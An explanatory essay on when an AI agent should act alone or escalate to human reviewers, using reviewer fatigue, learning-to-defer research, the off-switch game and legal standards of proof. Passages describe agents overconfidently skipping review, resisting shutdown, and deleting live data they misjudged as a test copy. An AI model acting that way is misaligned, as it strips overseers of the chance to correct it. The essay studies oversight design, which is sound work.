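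A stricter threshold can let more errors through if staff catch a smaller share of them when they have more cases to review. Of the 100 logged refunds, 20 were wrong. A threshold of 0.80 sends 20 cases to staff, including 10 wrong ones, and the agent issues the other 10 wrong refunds itself. If staff catch 90 percent of the errors sent to them, they miss 1, and 11 wrong refunds go out in total. A threshold of 0.95 sends 60 cases to staff, including 18 wrong ones, and the agent issues only 2 wrong refunds itself. But if staff catch 40 percent of the errors under this heavier load, they miss about 11, and about 13 wrong refunds go out. In this example, the stricter threshold is safer only if staff catch more than 50 percent of the errors in the 60 cases.

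Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated human review of a coding agent, using 125 actions chosen to be hard to judge. The reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of cases, called the capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a floor of 20 percent. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72 percent of actions and let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones, compared with 39 percent when every action was escalated. With capacities of 10 and 25, the safest policy escalated 64 percent of actions.

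Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers of agents. Still, the simulation shows that escalating everything can be the more dangerous policy if reviewers tire in roughly this way.

The review cost c_e leaves out the effect of each prompt on the reviewer's attention. If the catch rate in Anthropic's study fell linearly from 17 percent to 5 percent over 50 prompts, each prompt lowered it by about a quarter of a percentage point. If one $5,000 mistake is still to come in the session, a needless prompt adds about $12 in expected losses to the $5 cost of the review itself. A gate that counts only the $5 will therefore send too many actions for review.

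Some reviewers stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Some users accepted that risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session.

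Reviewers may also miss errors because a run of success makes them relax, even if they aren't tired. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after an obvious failure, but in 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. One more programming task is unlikely to have exhausted anyone. The second figure comes from only six people, but if the effect is real, a rested reviewer of a reliable agent would still miss a lot.

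Designers also can't assume that reviewers will read each prompt more closely if they get fewer of them. Yan had another group write standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 67 percent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 percent among participants who judged every action. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. Each session involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is too little to test fatigue.

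### Sending cases where people do better

A single catch rate hides large differences between cases. The staff may be excellent at judging whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle but no better than the agent at spotting a duplicate payment. A family of methods called learning to defer trains the gate on these differences.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the term "learning to defer" for systems in which a model either decides a case or passes it to a person. Ordinary rejection training applies a fixed penalty when the model passes a case. Learning to defer instead uses the loss from the person's decision as the penalty. If that loss is the same in every case, the two methods are equivalent, so the fixed-penalty threshold is a special case of learning to defer. They give the example of a model that is poor at recognizing melanomas without pigment.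 A fixed threshold would send these cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when only accuracy counts, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that case. Their framework also allows a cost for consulting the expert. With that cost, the system should defer when h − p is greater than 1/R, where h is the expert's chance of being right, p is the model's, and R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of consulting the expert.

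The catch-rate formula is a version of this rule. A reviewer who never refuses a right action makes the correct decision with probability p + (1 − p)d. Substituting this probability for h gives d(1 − p) > 1/R, the condition for escalating derived above.

With the kettle's ratio of 8, the human has to be at least 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the agent to justify a review. Suppose the agent is 80 percent sure about both a cracked kettle and a duplicate payment, while staff are right 97 percent of the time about the kettle and 82 percent about the payment. The agent should escalate the kettle and decide the payment itself, but a threshold on p alone would treat them the same way because p is 80 percent for both.

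To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag give the model one extra output, "defer". The training data are past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the correct answer, and also rewards "defer" when the expert was right. They prove that, in the ideal case, minimizing this training loss recovers the best rule. Training prediction and deferral together matters when the model is limited, because the model can then specialize in the cases that the expert handles badly.

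An agent's operator may struggle to collect those data. If 1 percent of 10,000 logged actions were wrong, the operator would have only 100 errors from which to learn where reviewers do better. Treating approvals as correct answers would make matters worse, because a gate trained on them could learn the reviewer's habits, including mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

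Recent work no longer assumes that the human performs equally well all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a gate that also tracks how many cases the person has handled. It can send a hard case to a fresh reviewer and keep a similar one from a tired reviewer. On four image-classification datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods at every level of coverage. The reviewers were simulations whose accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Training used a curve of the same general shape, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to people.

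Asking a person for information can also work better than handing them the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a case in which the machine has one piece of information and the expert can supply another, such as a patient's oral history. In this case, no rule for choosing between their decisions is right more than half the time, but a model that has both pieces is always right. In the shop, a staff member who knows that the courier dropped the parcel may help more by telling the agent than by taking over the refund.

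### When an uncertain agent gains by deferring

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that aims to serve a person would let that person stop it. In the game, a robot can take an action, propose it and wait for permission, or switch itself off. The person knows how much the action is worth to her. The robot is uncertain of that value but tries to get the best outcome for her.

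Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that a customer wants her account deleted. Deleting it is worth $50 if she does and costs her $500 if she doesn't. Deleting without asking is worth $22.50 on average, since 95 percent of $50 is $47.50 and 5 percent of $500 is $25. If the agent asks first and she always chooses correctly, she avoids the $25 average loss, and the average value rises to $47.50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is perfectly rational, waiting for her answer is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot learns about what she wants from her answer, and in this game asking is free. If asking costs $5, the basic threshold of 99 percent applies again.

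Human error weakens the result. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, in their example, shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's decision to press the switch says almost nothing about whether the car is driving badly. For a person who makes some mistakes, and a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, they derive the gain from waiting:

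Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate. π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its true value rises, and E[π′] is the average of π′. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and this benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her overrides would cause if they were random.

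In the account deletion example, a reviewer who refused 5 percent of requests regardless of their content would catch 5 percent of the wrong deletions, but she would also block 5 percent of the right ones, which are far more numerous. Waiting for her would be worth 95 percent of $22.50, or about $21.40, which is less than deleting at once.

Letting an agent do this calculation for itself is risky. An overconfident agent that also has a low opinion of its reviewers will conclude that it shouldn't ask them, and it may be wrong about both itself and them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less incentive to permit a shutdown when it is too certain of the person's wishes and knows she is irrational. The operator should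 therefore measure d and set the threshold outside the agent's control.

### Better review

A catch rate of 13.6 percent could support either removing the reviewer or giving her something better to review. Some evidence suggests that design can raise d, and the choice depends on how much.

Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a plain prompt gives the reviewer no way to spot the problem. Similarly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its reports of file damage partly to prompts that users couldn't interpret because the prompts showed commands but not their effects.

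In the experiment, each of four groups of 20 volunteers saw a different screen. With a plain prompt, they approved 55.0 percent of unsafe actions. Adding the exact details of the tool call reduced this to 43.3 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5 percent. The fourth screen arranged the same facts around a one-sentence summary of what the action would do, and the rate was 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The added benefit of the summary was uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 points in its favour, but the 95 percent interval included zero.

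With the summary screen, refusals of harmless actions rose from 8.3 to 14.2 percent, and the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. We can use the relaxed formula to weigh these drawbacks against the benefit. For an account deletion at 90 percent confidence, a $5 review with the plain prompt saves about $14 after all costs. A review with the summary screen saves about $22, even if it costs $10. Doubling the review time would be much harder to justify for every routine command.

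Telling reviewers how they did may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers their results on the first three tasks before they began the next three. The share of hidden defects the programmers fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the rise.

Other proposals would change what people review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes systems in which people review a plan before the agent starts, modify proposed actions, or receive a warning that an action is irreversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. Both ideas would direct attention to the cases where errors do the most harm, but neither comes with a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch. Making review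 easier can also mislead reviewers: Hossain and colleagues report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that an interface they tested helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

Improving review is most worthwhile when errors are expensive. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure of an action, and switching to the summary screen raises the reviewer's catch rate from 13.6 to 75.8 percent. If a mistake costs $5,000, the improvement is worth about $155 per review. If a mistake costs $25, it is worth 78 cents, and the shop should probably let the agent act or use an automated check. Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Anthropic's check would still have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers.

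## Why courts require different degrees of proof

The shop can look up what a wrong refund costs, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of a year in prison to an innocent person. Courts still have to decide how sure to be before they imprison someone. They use standards of proof, which set how strong the evidence must be before a court finds a fact proved. Common-law systems, such as those of the United States and England, have several. The table gives the main American ones, from weakest to strongest.

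| Standard | Rough meaning | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific grounds to suspect a crime | A brief stop by the police |
| Probable cause | Good reason to believe in a crime, though perhaps less than an even chance | An arrest or a search |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | An award of money in most civil cases |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Well above more likely than not | Commitment to a mental hospital, or an end to a parent's rights |
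| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | A criminal conviction |

The first two standards mostly govern steps that gather more evidence, and a mistaken police stop may be over in minutes. Ross (2024), in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, notes that British police can stop and search someone on "reasonable grounds for suspicion", and that a system that imprisoned people on the same grounds would be very different. The same evidence can meet one standard but not a higher one, so a criminal court may acquit a man of sexual assault and a civil court may then order him to pay compensation for it.

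### Three cases

In *In re Winship*, a judge found that a 12-year-old had committed theft, but conceded that the proof might meet only the lower civil standard. The child faced up to six years in a training school. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1970, holding that constitutional due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every fact that makes up a crime, and that children accused of crimes have the same protection as adults. The Court reasoned that a convicted defendant may lose his liberty and will bear the stigma of the conviction, and that the public needs to trust that courts don't condemn innocent people. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards "tenuous", but the justices replied that the trial judge had distinguished them when he conceded that the proof might meet only the civil one.

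Justice Harlan's concurring opinion comes closest to decision theory. He wrote that judges and jurors can't know for certain what happened, so they can only form a belief of some strength, which will sometimes be wrong. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people but convicts more innocent ones. The choice of standard should therefore reflect how much harm each error does. In a lawsuit over money, wrongly favouring one side is generally no worse than wrongly favouring the other, so "more likely than not" is enough. In a criminal case, Harlan thought it far worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty.

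In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much proof a state needs to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. Frank Addington's mother had asked Texas to commit him after police arrested him for threatening her. He admitted that he was mentally ill but denied that he was dangerous. The jury committed him on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". Addington argued that the state should have had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, while the Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

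The justices chose a standard between preponderance of the evidence and the criminal standard. They reasoned that with only a preponderance, a jury might commit someone over a few episodes of odd behaviour, and that a person who stands to lose much more than the state shouldn't have to share the risk of error equally with it. They rejected the criminal standard for three reasons. Doctors and relatives continue to observe a patient and so have further chances to correct a wrongful commitment. Releasing a seriously ill person harms that person too, so the two errors are closer in severity than they are in a criminal trial. And psychiatrists can rarely be certain enough to meet the criminal standard, so requiring it might prevent the state from committing people who badly need treatment.

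The last of these reasons doesn't fit the threshold formulas well, because their threshold τ depends on the costs of the errors. Weak evidence lowers p but doesn't change τ. If the error costs put the threshold at 99.9 percent and an agent's scores never reach it, the shop should send every such case to staff rather than lower the threshold until some pass. The Court had no staff to send cases to, so a standard that nobody could meet would have meant never committing anyone.

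The U.S. Supreme Court case *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned the permanent loss of parental rights. Officials in New York took Tina Santosky from her parents in 1973 after incidents of neglect, then her brother John, and then a third child, Jed, when he was three days old. In 1978 the county asked a court to end the parents' rights. The judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that the parents' visits with the children had been superficial and that they could not plan for the children's future.

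The justices held, by five votes to four, that a state needs at least clear and convincing evidence to end parents' rights. If a court wrongly refuses to end them, the child probably stays in foster care, which the majority called an "uneasy status quo". If it wrongly ends them, it destroys a family, and in New York that decision was final. Mistakes were also unusually likely because the legal criteria were vague, the state could outspend the parents, and if it lost it could try again, as it had after failing in 1976. The majority noted that New York already required clear and convincing evidence for traffic offences.

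Permanence doesn't fully explain the different standards, though. The same opinion describes a finding of juvenile delinquency as partly reversible, yet that finding requires the stricter, criminal standard. For cases about ending parental rights, the majority again cited the difficulty of proof, since courts must judge such things as a lack of affection between parent and child. It left states free to set a stricter standard. Congress had already required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before a state could end the rights of Native American parents.

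Justice Rehnquist, in dissent, wanted to judge New York's procedure as a whole, including the lawyers it provided and its efforts to reunite families. The majority replied that lawyers and hearings put information before the judge, but only the standard of proof determines how sure the judge has to be. The same distinction applies to an agent. A developer who adds a second lookup of the customer's order can reasonably expect p to rise, but the lookup doesn't change the cost of a wrong refund, so it is no reason to lower τ.

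### Kaplan's formula

Harlan cited a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan, who had put the comparison of errors into a formula. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (2012) set it out. Let P be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person, and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. Acquittal does harm only if the defendant is guilty, so its expected harm is P·Dg. Conviction does harm only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − P)Di. The court should convict when

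P·Dg > (1 − P)Di

Adding P·Di to both sides gives P(Dg + Di) > Di. Dividing by Dg + Di then gives

P > Di/(Dg + Di) = 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, Dg/Di is 0.1 and the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 91 percent.

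The agent that could not ask a customer whether she wanted her account deleted had the same threshold, because wrongly deleting the account was ten times as bad as wrongly ignoring her. The agent's rule is identical to Kaplan's when the only choices are to act or do nothing.

The rule changes when the agent can escalate to a reviewer. Acquitting an innocent defendant does no harm, but a review has a cost, c_e, whether the agent was right or wrong. Replacing the expected harm of an acquittal, P·Dg, with the fixed cost c_e turns Kaplan's formula into 1 − 1/R, assuming the reviewer catches every error. The table uses the ratio Di/Dg for the court and the cost ratio R for the agent.

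| Ratio | Court convicts above | Agent acts without asking from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99% |

An agent shouldn't borrow a court's threshold, because the two ratios measure different things, even though the columns are nearly equal when errors do great harm. A wrong account deletion is ten times as bad as wrongly doing nothing but a hundred times as bad as a review, so the agent's threshold for acting alone rose from 91 to 99 percent once it could ask a competent reviewer.

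A court has nobody else to ask when it is unsure, and Ross points out that it can't end a case with a "maybe", because the accused either goes free or faces punishment. Even Scotland's traditional third verdict, "not proven", released the accused just as "not guilty" did. In a civil case, even doing nothing isn't neutral, because a court that refuses compensation has decided that the injured person will bear the loss, according to the notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

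### Harms and numbers of errors

DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that the number of guilty defendants a court frees for each innocent one it convicts depends on its threshold for conviction, on how well juries distinguish the guilty from the innocent, and on what share of defendants are guilty. A court with a 91 percent threshold can therefore have any ratio of these errors, not necessarily the ten to one in Blackstone's remark.

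Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people, and their perfectly calibrated juries convict anyone they consider at least 91 percent likely to be guilty.

| Probabilities of guilt | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Acquitted | Guilty people acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A: 900 people at 95%, 100 at 10% | 900 | 45 | 100 | 10 |
| Court B: 100 people at 99%, 900 at 80% | 100 | 1 | 900 | 720 |

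Two courts can both regard a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and both apply that view correctly, yet have very different numbers of each. Court A convicts 45 innocent people and frees 10 guilty ones, while Court B convicts one innocent person and frees 720 guilty ones.

Court A could reach a ratio of ten wrongful acquittals to one wrongful conviction by acquitting about 303 of the 900 people it is 95 percent sure are guilty. It would then convict about 30 innocent people and free about 298 guilty ones. If a wrongful acquittal counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful conviction as ten, the total harm would rise from 460 units to about 596. The court would also have to choose the 303 people arbitrarily, because the evidence against all 900 is equally strong. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the problem is aiming for a particular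 ratio of errors.

Lawyers have confused the two ideas as well. In DeKay's account, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe took Harlan to mean that the criminal standard exists to make wrongful acquittals more common than wrongful convictions. Harlan had claimed only that a lower standard shifts the balance between the two errors.

A manager who reads an agent's log could make the same mistake. For the 100 refunds, the best threshold produced 42 needless escalations and 2 wrong refunds, a ratio of 21 to 1, although a wrong refund cost only 8 times as much as a review. The manager might conclude that the threshold is too high and lower it to 0.80. That would produce 10 errors of each kind and raise the total cost from $380 to $500. The log is still useful for checking calibration, but the manager can't tell from its ratio of errors whether the threshold is right.

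### What judges and jurors think the words mean

American courts rarely attach numbers to these standards. Some judges won't define reasonable doubt, and Illinois instructs its judges not to. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite a 1954 opinion in which the Supreme Court said that attempts to explain the phrase don't usually make it clearer to jurors.

For *Quantifying Burdens of Proof* (1971), Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked state and federal trial judges across the country to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a probability. According to *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (2016), about a third of those who replied said 100 percent, a third 90 or 95 percent, and a third 80 percent.

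Kaplan's formula shows how far apart these answers are. Solved for the ratio of harms, it gives Di/Dg = P/(1 − P). A judge who convicts at 80 percent treats a wrongful conviction as 4 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who convicts at 95 percent treats it as 19 times as bad. A judge who required 100 percent would have to acquit everyone. The judges who gave that answer were probably expressing how seriously they take the standard, so none of the answers should be read too literally.

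Judges agreed more about the civil standard. Most put a preponderance just above 50 percent, but the jurors in the study disagreed. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, a reply published the same year, sides with the judges and warns that the disagreement may be a very serious defect in the system, since jurors apply the standard.

Later surveys still found a spread in the answers. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, surveyed the federal judges about nine standards and concluded that the standards are ambiguous. An opinion in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996) cites an earlier poll in which judges put proof beyond a reasonable doubt anywhere from 76 to 95 percent. In Kaplan's terms, a judge who answered 95 percent considered a wrongful conviction, relative to a wrongful acquittal, about six times as bad as a judge who answered 76 percent did. The opinion also reports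 a survey of jurors who read different definitions of reasonable doubt. The average answer ranged from 79.4 to 93.9 percent depending on the wording, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

A District of Columbia appeal court used such numbers in reviewing a robbery case. The trial judge had found a juvenile guilty on eyewitness evidence alone, although the identification was made with a certainty of only "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* recounts that the appeal court reversed the finding two to one, relying partly on Simon and Mahan. The majority said that very few judges, if any, would accept 80 percent as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is hard to reconcile with a survey in which a third of judges gave that figure. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". A simpler objection is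 that nobody knew how often identifications made with a certainty of seven or eight are right, so the majority was comparing an uncalibrated score with a threshold.

People may also apply a different standard of proof from the one they say they require. The Legal Watchdog (2018), a law blog, describes studies in which mock jurors said what share of the evidence favoured the prosecution. Nearly everyone who put it above 65 percent voted guilty, and nearly everyone who put it below 60 percent voted not guilty. The blog takes this as proof that people convict on far too little evidence. That may be right, but a share of the evidence isn't a probability of guilt, because a juror could think that a third of the evidence points to innocence and still find the rest overwhelming.

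Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, found a different inconsistency. Jurors' thresholds varied significantly depending on whether they stated how certain they needed to be or assigned values to the four possible outcomes (convicting or acquitting a guilty person, and convicting or acquitting an innocent one). Connolly attributes the gap to people's uncertainty about whether convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one is more serious, not to the method of asking.

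The threshold a juror states can differ from the one her own values imply. Suppose she says she needs to be 90 percent sure to convict. On a scale from 0 to 100, she scores either correct verdict 100, a wrongful conviction 0, and a wrongful acquittal 20. A wrongful conviction is then 100 points worse than the right verdict and a wrongful acquittal 80 points worse, so her scores imply a threshold of 100/180, or about 56 percent. For a threshold of 91 percent, she would have to score a wrongful acquittal 90, almost as good as the right verdict. Many people who admire Blackstone's remark might hesitate to score the acquittal of a murderer that high.

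A shop manager has the same problem if she asks for a 99 percent threshold but would pay for only ten reviews to stop one wrong refund. Asking her for both numbers at least exposes the conflict, and she can then decide which one she believes.

There is evidence for writing a chosen threshold as a number. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (Kagehiro, 1990) reviews research in which mock jurors received definitions of the three trial standards. Verdicts for the plaintiff became less common as the standard became stricter, as intended, when the definitions included probabilities, but not when they used only words.

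### Fixed or flexible standards

The same criminal standard applies to war crimes and petty theft. In Ross's example from English civil law, courts use the balance of probabilities (the English name for the preponderance standard) to decide both whether a hedge is overgrown and whether the state should take a child from its home. Outside court, people usually want to be surer when more is at stake, such as when they bet a year's salary rather than £20.

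Kaplan's formula implies that the standard of proof should vary, because the harms of a wrong verdict differ from one crime to the next. It may be better to free ten murderers than to execute one innocent person, but it is much harder to believe that freeing them is better than wrongly fining one person £100 for stealing a chocolate bar. Kaplan considered telling jurors to convict only if the probability of guilt was above 99.5 percent. He objected partly because no single figure could be right when the harms vary with the crime and even with the defendant.

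Defenders of a fixed standard appeal to equality and to public confidence. Ross doesn't think equality requires identical treatment, since many countries already give juries to people accused of serious crimes and a single judge to everyone else. The worry about confidence is stronger, because people might regard sexual assault convictions as second-class if they were easier to obtain than fraud convictions. The U.S. Supreme Court gave another reason in *Santosky*, where it refused to let judges set the standard case by case. Both sides need to know at the start how the risk of error will be divided between them, so the standard has to be "calibrated in advance" for a whole class of proceedings.

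The formula's flexibility could also have the unwelcome result of a lower standard of proof for murder than for petty theft. This could happen if murderers were especially likely to kill again and long sentences were especially good at preventing it, because acquitting a guilty murderer would then do enormous harm. The philosopher Larry Laudan has proposed something similar for "serial felons", whom juries would convict on clear and convincing evidence, or roughly 70 percent.

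Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, shows that a criminal record would then count against a defendant twice, because it lowers the threshold and raises the jurors' estimate of guilt before they hear any other evidence. If the record alone makes them 80 percent sure, they are already above the 70 percent threshold. They would still convict if the rest of the evidence were 1.7 times as likely to arise for an innocent person as for a guilty one. Koppl adds that the police would have a reason to pin unsolved crimes on people with records, because those people would be easier to convict.

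Ross takes a position between the two, arguing that a harsher punishment should raise the standard of proof. A court that cuts off thieves' hands should require better proof than one that fines them. But the danger of releasing a guilty person should never lower the standard. A conviction means that the community may blame and punish someone, whereas an acquittal means only that the evidence wasn't strong enough. Ross also suspects that the present system may be more flexible than it looks, since jurors can quietly adjust what they count as a reasonable doubt.

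Under a fully flexible standard, an agent calculates the threshold τ for each action from that action's own costs. Under a standard fixed by category, the operator sets one threshold for all refunds, another for all deletions, and so on. If a shop requires 95 percent confidence for every refund and a review costs $5, a $40 refund at 93 percent goes to staff, which wastes $2.20 because the expected loss without a review is only $2.80. A $4,000 refund at 96 percent goes out without a review, with an expected loss of $160, although the right threshold for it is 99.875 percent. A fixed threshold costs more when the stakes within a category vary more widely.

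The flexible approach is dangerous because the agent may estimate both the probability that it is right and the harm an error would do. An agent that mistakes the shop's live customer database for a test copy will be nearly certain that deleting it is right, and will also estimate the harm from an error as close to zero. As with Koppl's serial felons, a single belief raises the probability and lowers the threshold. A threshold that the operator has fixed for every database deletion does not depend on that belief.

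The shop can combine approaches by fixing the formula in advance and taking the amount of each refund from the order records, so that τ rises with the stakes but the agent can't influence it. Software can easily calculate a threshold for every refund, whereas courts would struggle to write a new standard for every trial. A fixed category is probably safer when there is no reliable record of how much a loss matters, as with ten years of family photographs.

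Ross's asymmetry applies to only some of an agent's actions, because it depends on the blame that a conviction carries. Issuing a refund doesn't blame anyone, but acting on suspected fraud can. Freezing a card for an hour resembles a police stop, and the potential loss from a missed theft can justify it on fairly weak suspicion. Closing a customer's account and recording her as a fraudster is much closer to a conviction, and the money the shop might lose to other thieves is a poor reason to accept weaker evidence against her.

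## Legal objections to a bare probability threshold

Courts often defend the high criminal standard of proof by pointing to how much a defendant stands to lose. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, replies that high stakes alone don't justify a high threshold, because they can also make a wrongful acquittal worse. If the harms of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal both grow tenfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold.

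An agent's developer can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent that monitors the shop's servers suspects that an intruder is copying customer records, and proposes to take the website offline. Doing so needlessly would lose $5,000 of sales. If asking a person first costs only $5, R is 1,000 and the threshold is 99.9 percent. But suppose it takes twenty minutes to reach anyone, and a real intruder would do $2,500 of damage in that time. If p is the probability that the intruder is real, waiting costs 2,500p + 5 dollars on average and acting costs 5,000(1 − p), so the agent should take the site down once p exceeds about 67 percent.

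Kaplow also wants the rule to count the consequences of correct decisions. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) gives a formula that does this. The threshold is a/(a + b), where a is how much better it is to acquit an innocent person than to convict one, and b is how much better it is to convict a guilty person than to acquit one. The legal scholar Lillquist scores a correct acquittal 0, a correct conviction 1, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. So a is 10 and b is 2, which gives a threshold of 83 percent, compared with 91 percent under Kaplan's formula. Other proposals keep the ten-to-one ratio between the errors but value correct verdicts differently, and their thresholds range from 55 to 95 percent. In the server example, the $2,500 is the benefit of a correct and prompt shutdown. A developer who counted only the harm of needless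 shutdowns would leave it out and arrive at a threshold of 99.9 percent.

A standard of proof also changes what people do before any case begins. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling. A doctor who fears a mistaken malpractice verdict may turn away high-risk patients. A stricter standard can therefore increase the number of mistaken verdicts. Suppose that under a lax standard surgeons perform 1,000 risky operations carefully, and courts wrongly find against them in 4 percent, or 40 cases. Under a stricter standard the rate falls to 3 percent, but surgeons perform 2,000 such operations, and the courts make 60 mistakes. The stricter standard may still be better, since 1,000 more patients have their operations.

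### Past acts and future conduct

Kaplow (2013) argues in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that the best rule depends on whether the law is being used to judge a past act or control a future one. He states both rules as likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if an act is harmful, divided by its probability if the act is harmless. Evidence that appears in 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones has a ratio of 10, although it is rare in both.

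The ratio isn't a probability of guilt. To get one, a court has to start from the odds before it saw the evidence and apply Bayes' theorem:

odds before × likelihood ratio = odds after

If one act in five is harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 4 before considering any evidence about a particular act. Evidence that is 10 times as likely when an act is harmful as when it is harmless raises those odds to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71 percent.

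When a regulator decides whether to license a drug or a nuclear plant, its decision directly controls what happens next. It should prohibit the activity when

likelihood ratio > (P(harmless) × loss) / (P(harmful) × gain)

Here the loss is the cost of prohibiting something harmless, and the gain is the benefit of prohibiting something harmful. The doctor's treatment decision has the same form. Suppose a patient is four times as likely to be well as ill, and treating an ill patient does 100 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm. The right-hand side is then 0.04. An uninformative test has a ratio of 1, which is above 0.04, so the doctor should treat the patient even after such a test.

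A court that punishes past acts can't undo them, and Kaplow values its verdicts for their effect on later behaviour. The rule becomes

likelihood ratio > (chilling × loss) / (deterrence × gain)

where chilling and deterrence measure how strongly harmless and harmful acts respond to a greater risk of punishment. The loss and gain now come from acts that people decide not to commit. The share of acts that are harmful has dropped out of the formula, although the preponderance standard depends on it. Kaplow therefore prefers likelihood ratios to final probabilities. The strength of the evidence matters under both rules, whereas the final probability is only part of what a regulator needs and is the wrong target for a court that aims to deter.

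Most of an agent's actions resemble the licensing decision, so the rule should use the agent's confidence as long as it also includes the costs. The other rule becomes relevant when customers can learn how the gate works. Suppose 950 of 1,000 claims with a photograph of a cracked kettle are honest, so the agent is 95 percent sure of each one and issues the refund. Dishonest customers then discover that any photograph will do and submit 150 more claims with borrowed pictures. Now only 950 of 1,150 claims, or 83 percent, are honest. That is below the kettle's threshold of 87.5 percent, but an agent calibrated on last year's log would still report 95 percent confidence.

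### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

In a hypothetical case, a rodeo's organizers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organizers sue John, whom a photograph shows in the crowd. On these figures he is 70 percent likely to be a gatecrasher, which seems to satisfy the civil standard. If only 100 people had paid, the probability would be 90 percent. Many people would still refuse to hold John liable, even though a court that found against all 1,000 spectators would make 100 mistakes and one that dismissed every claim would make 900.

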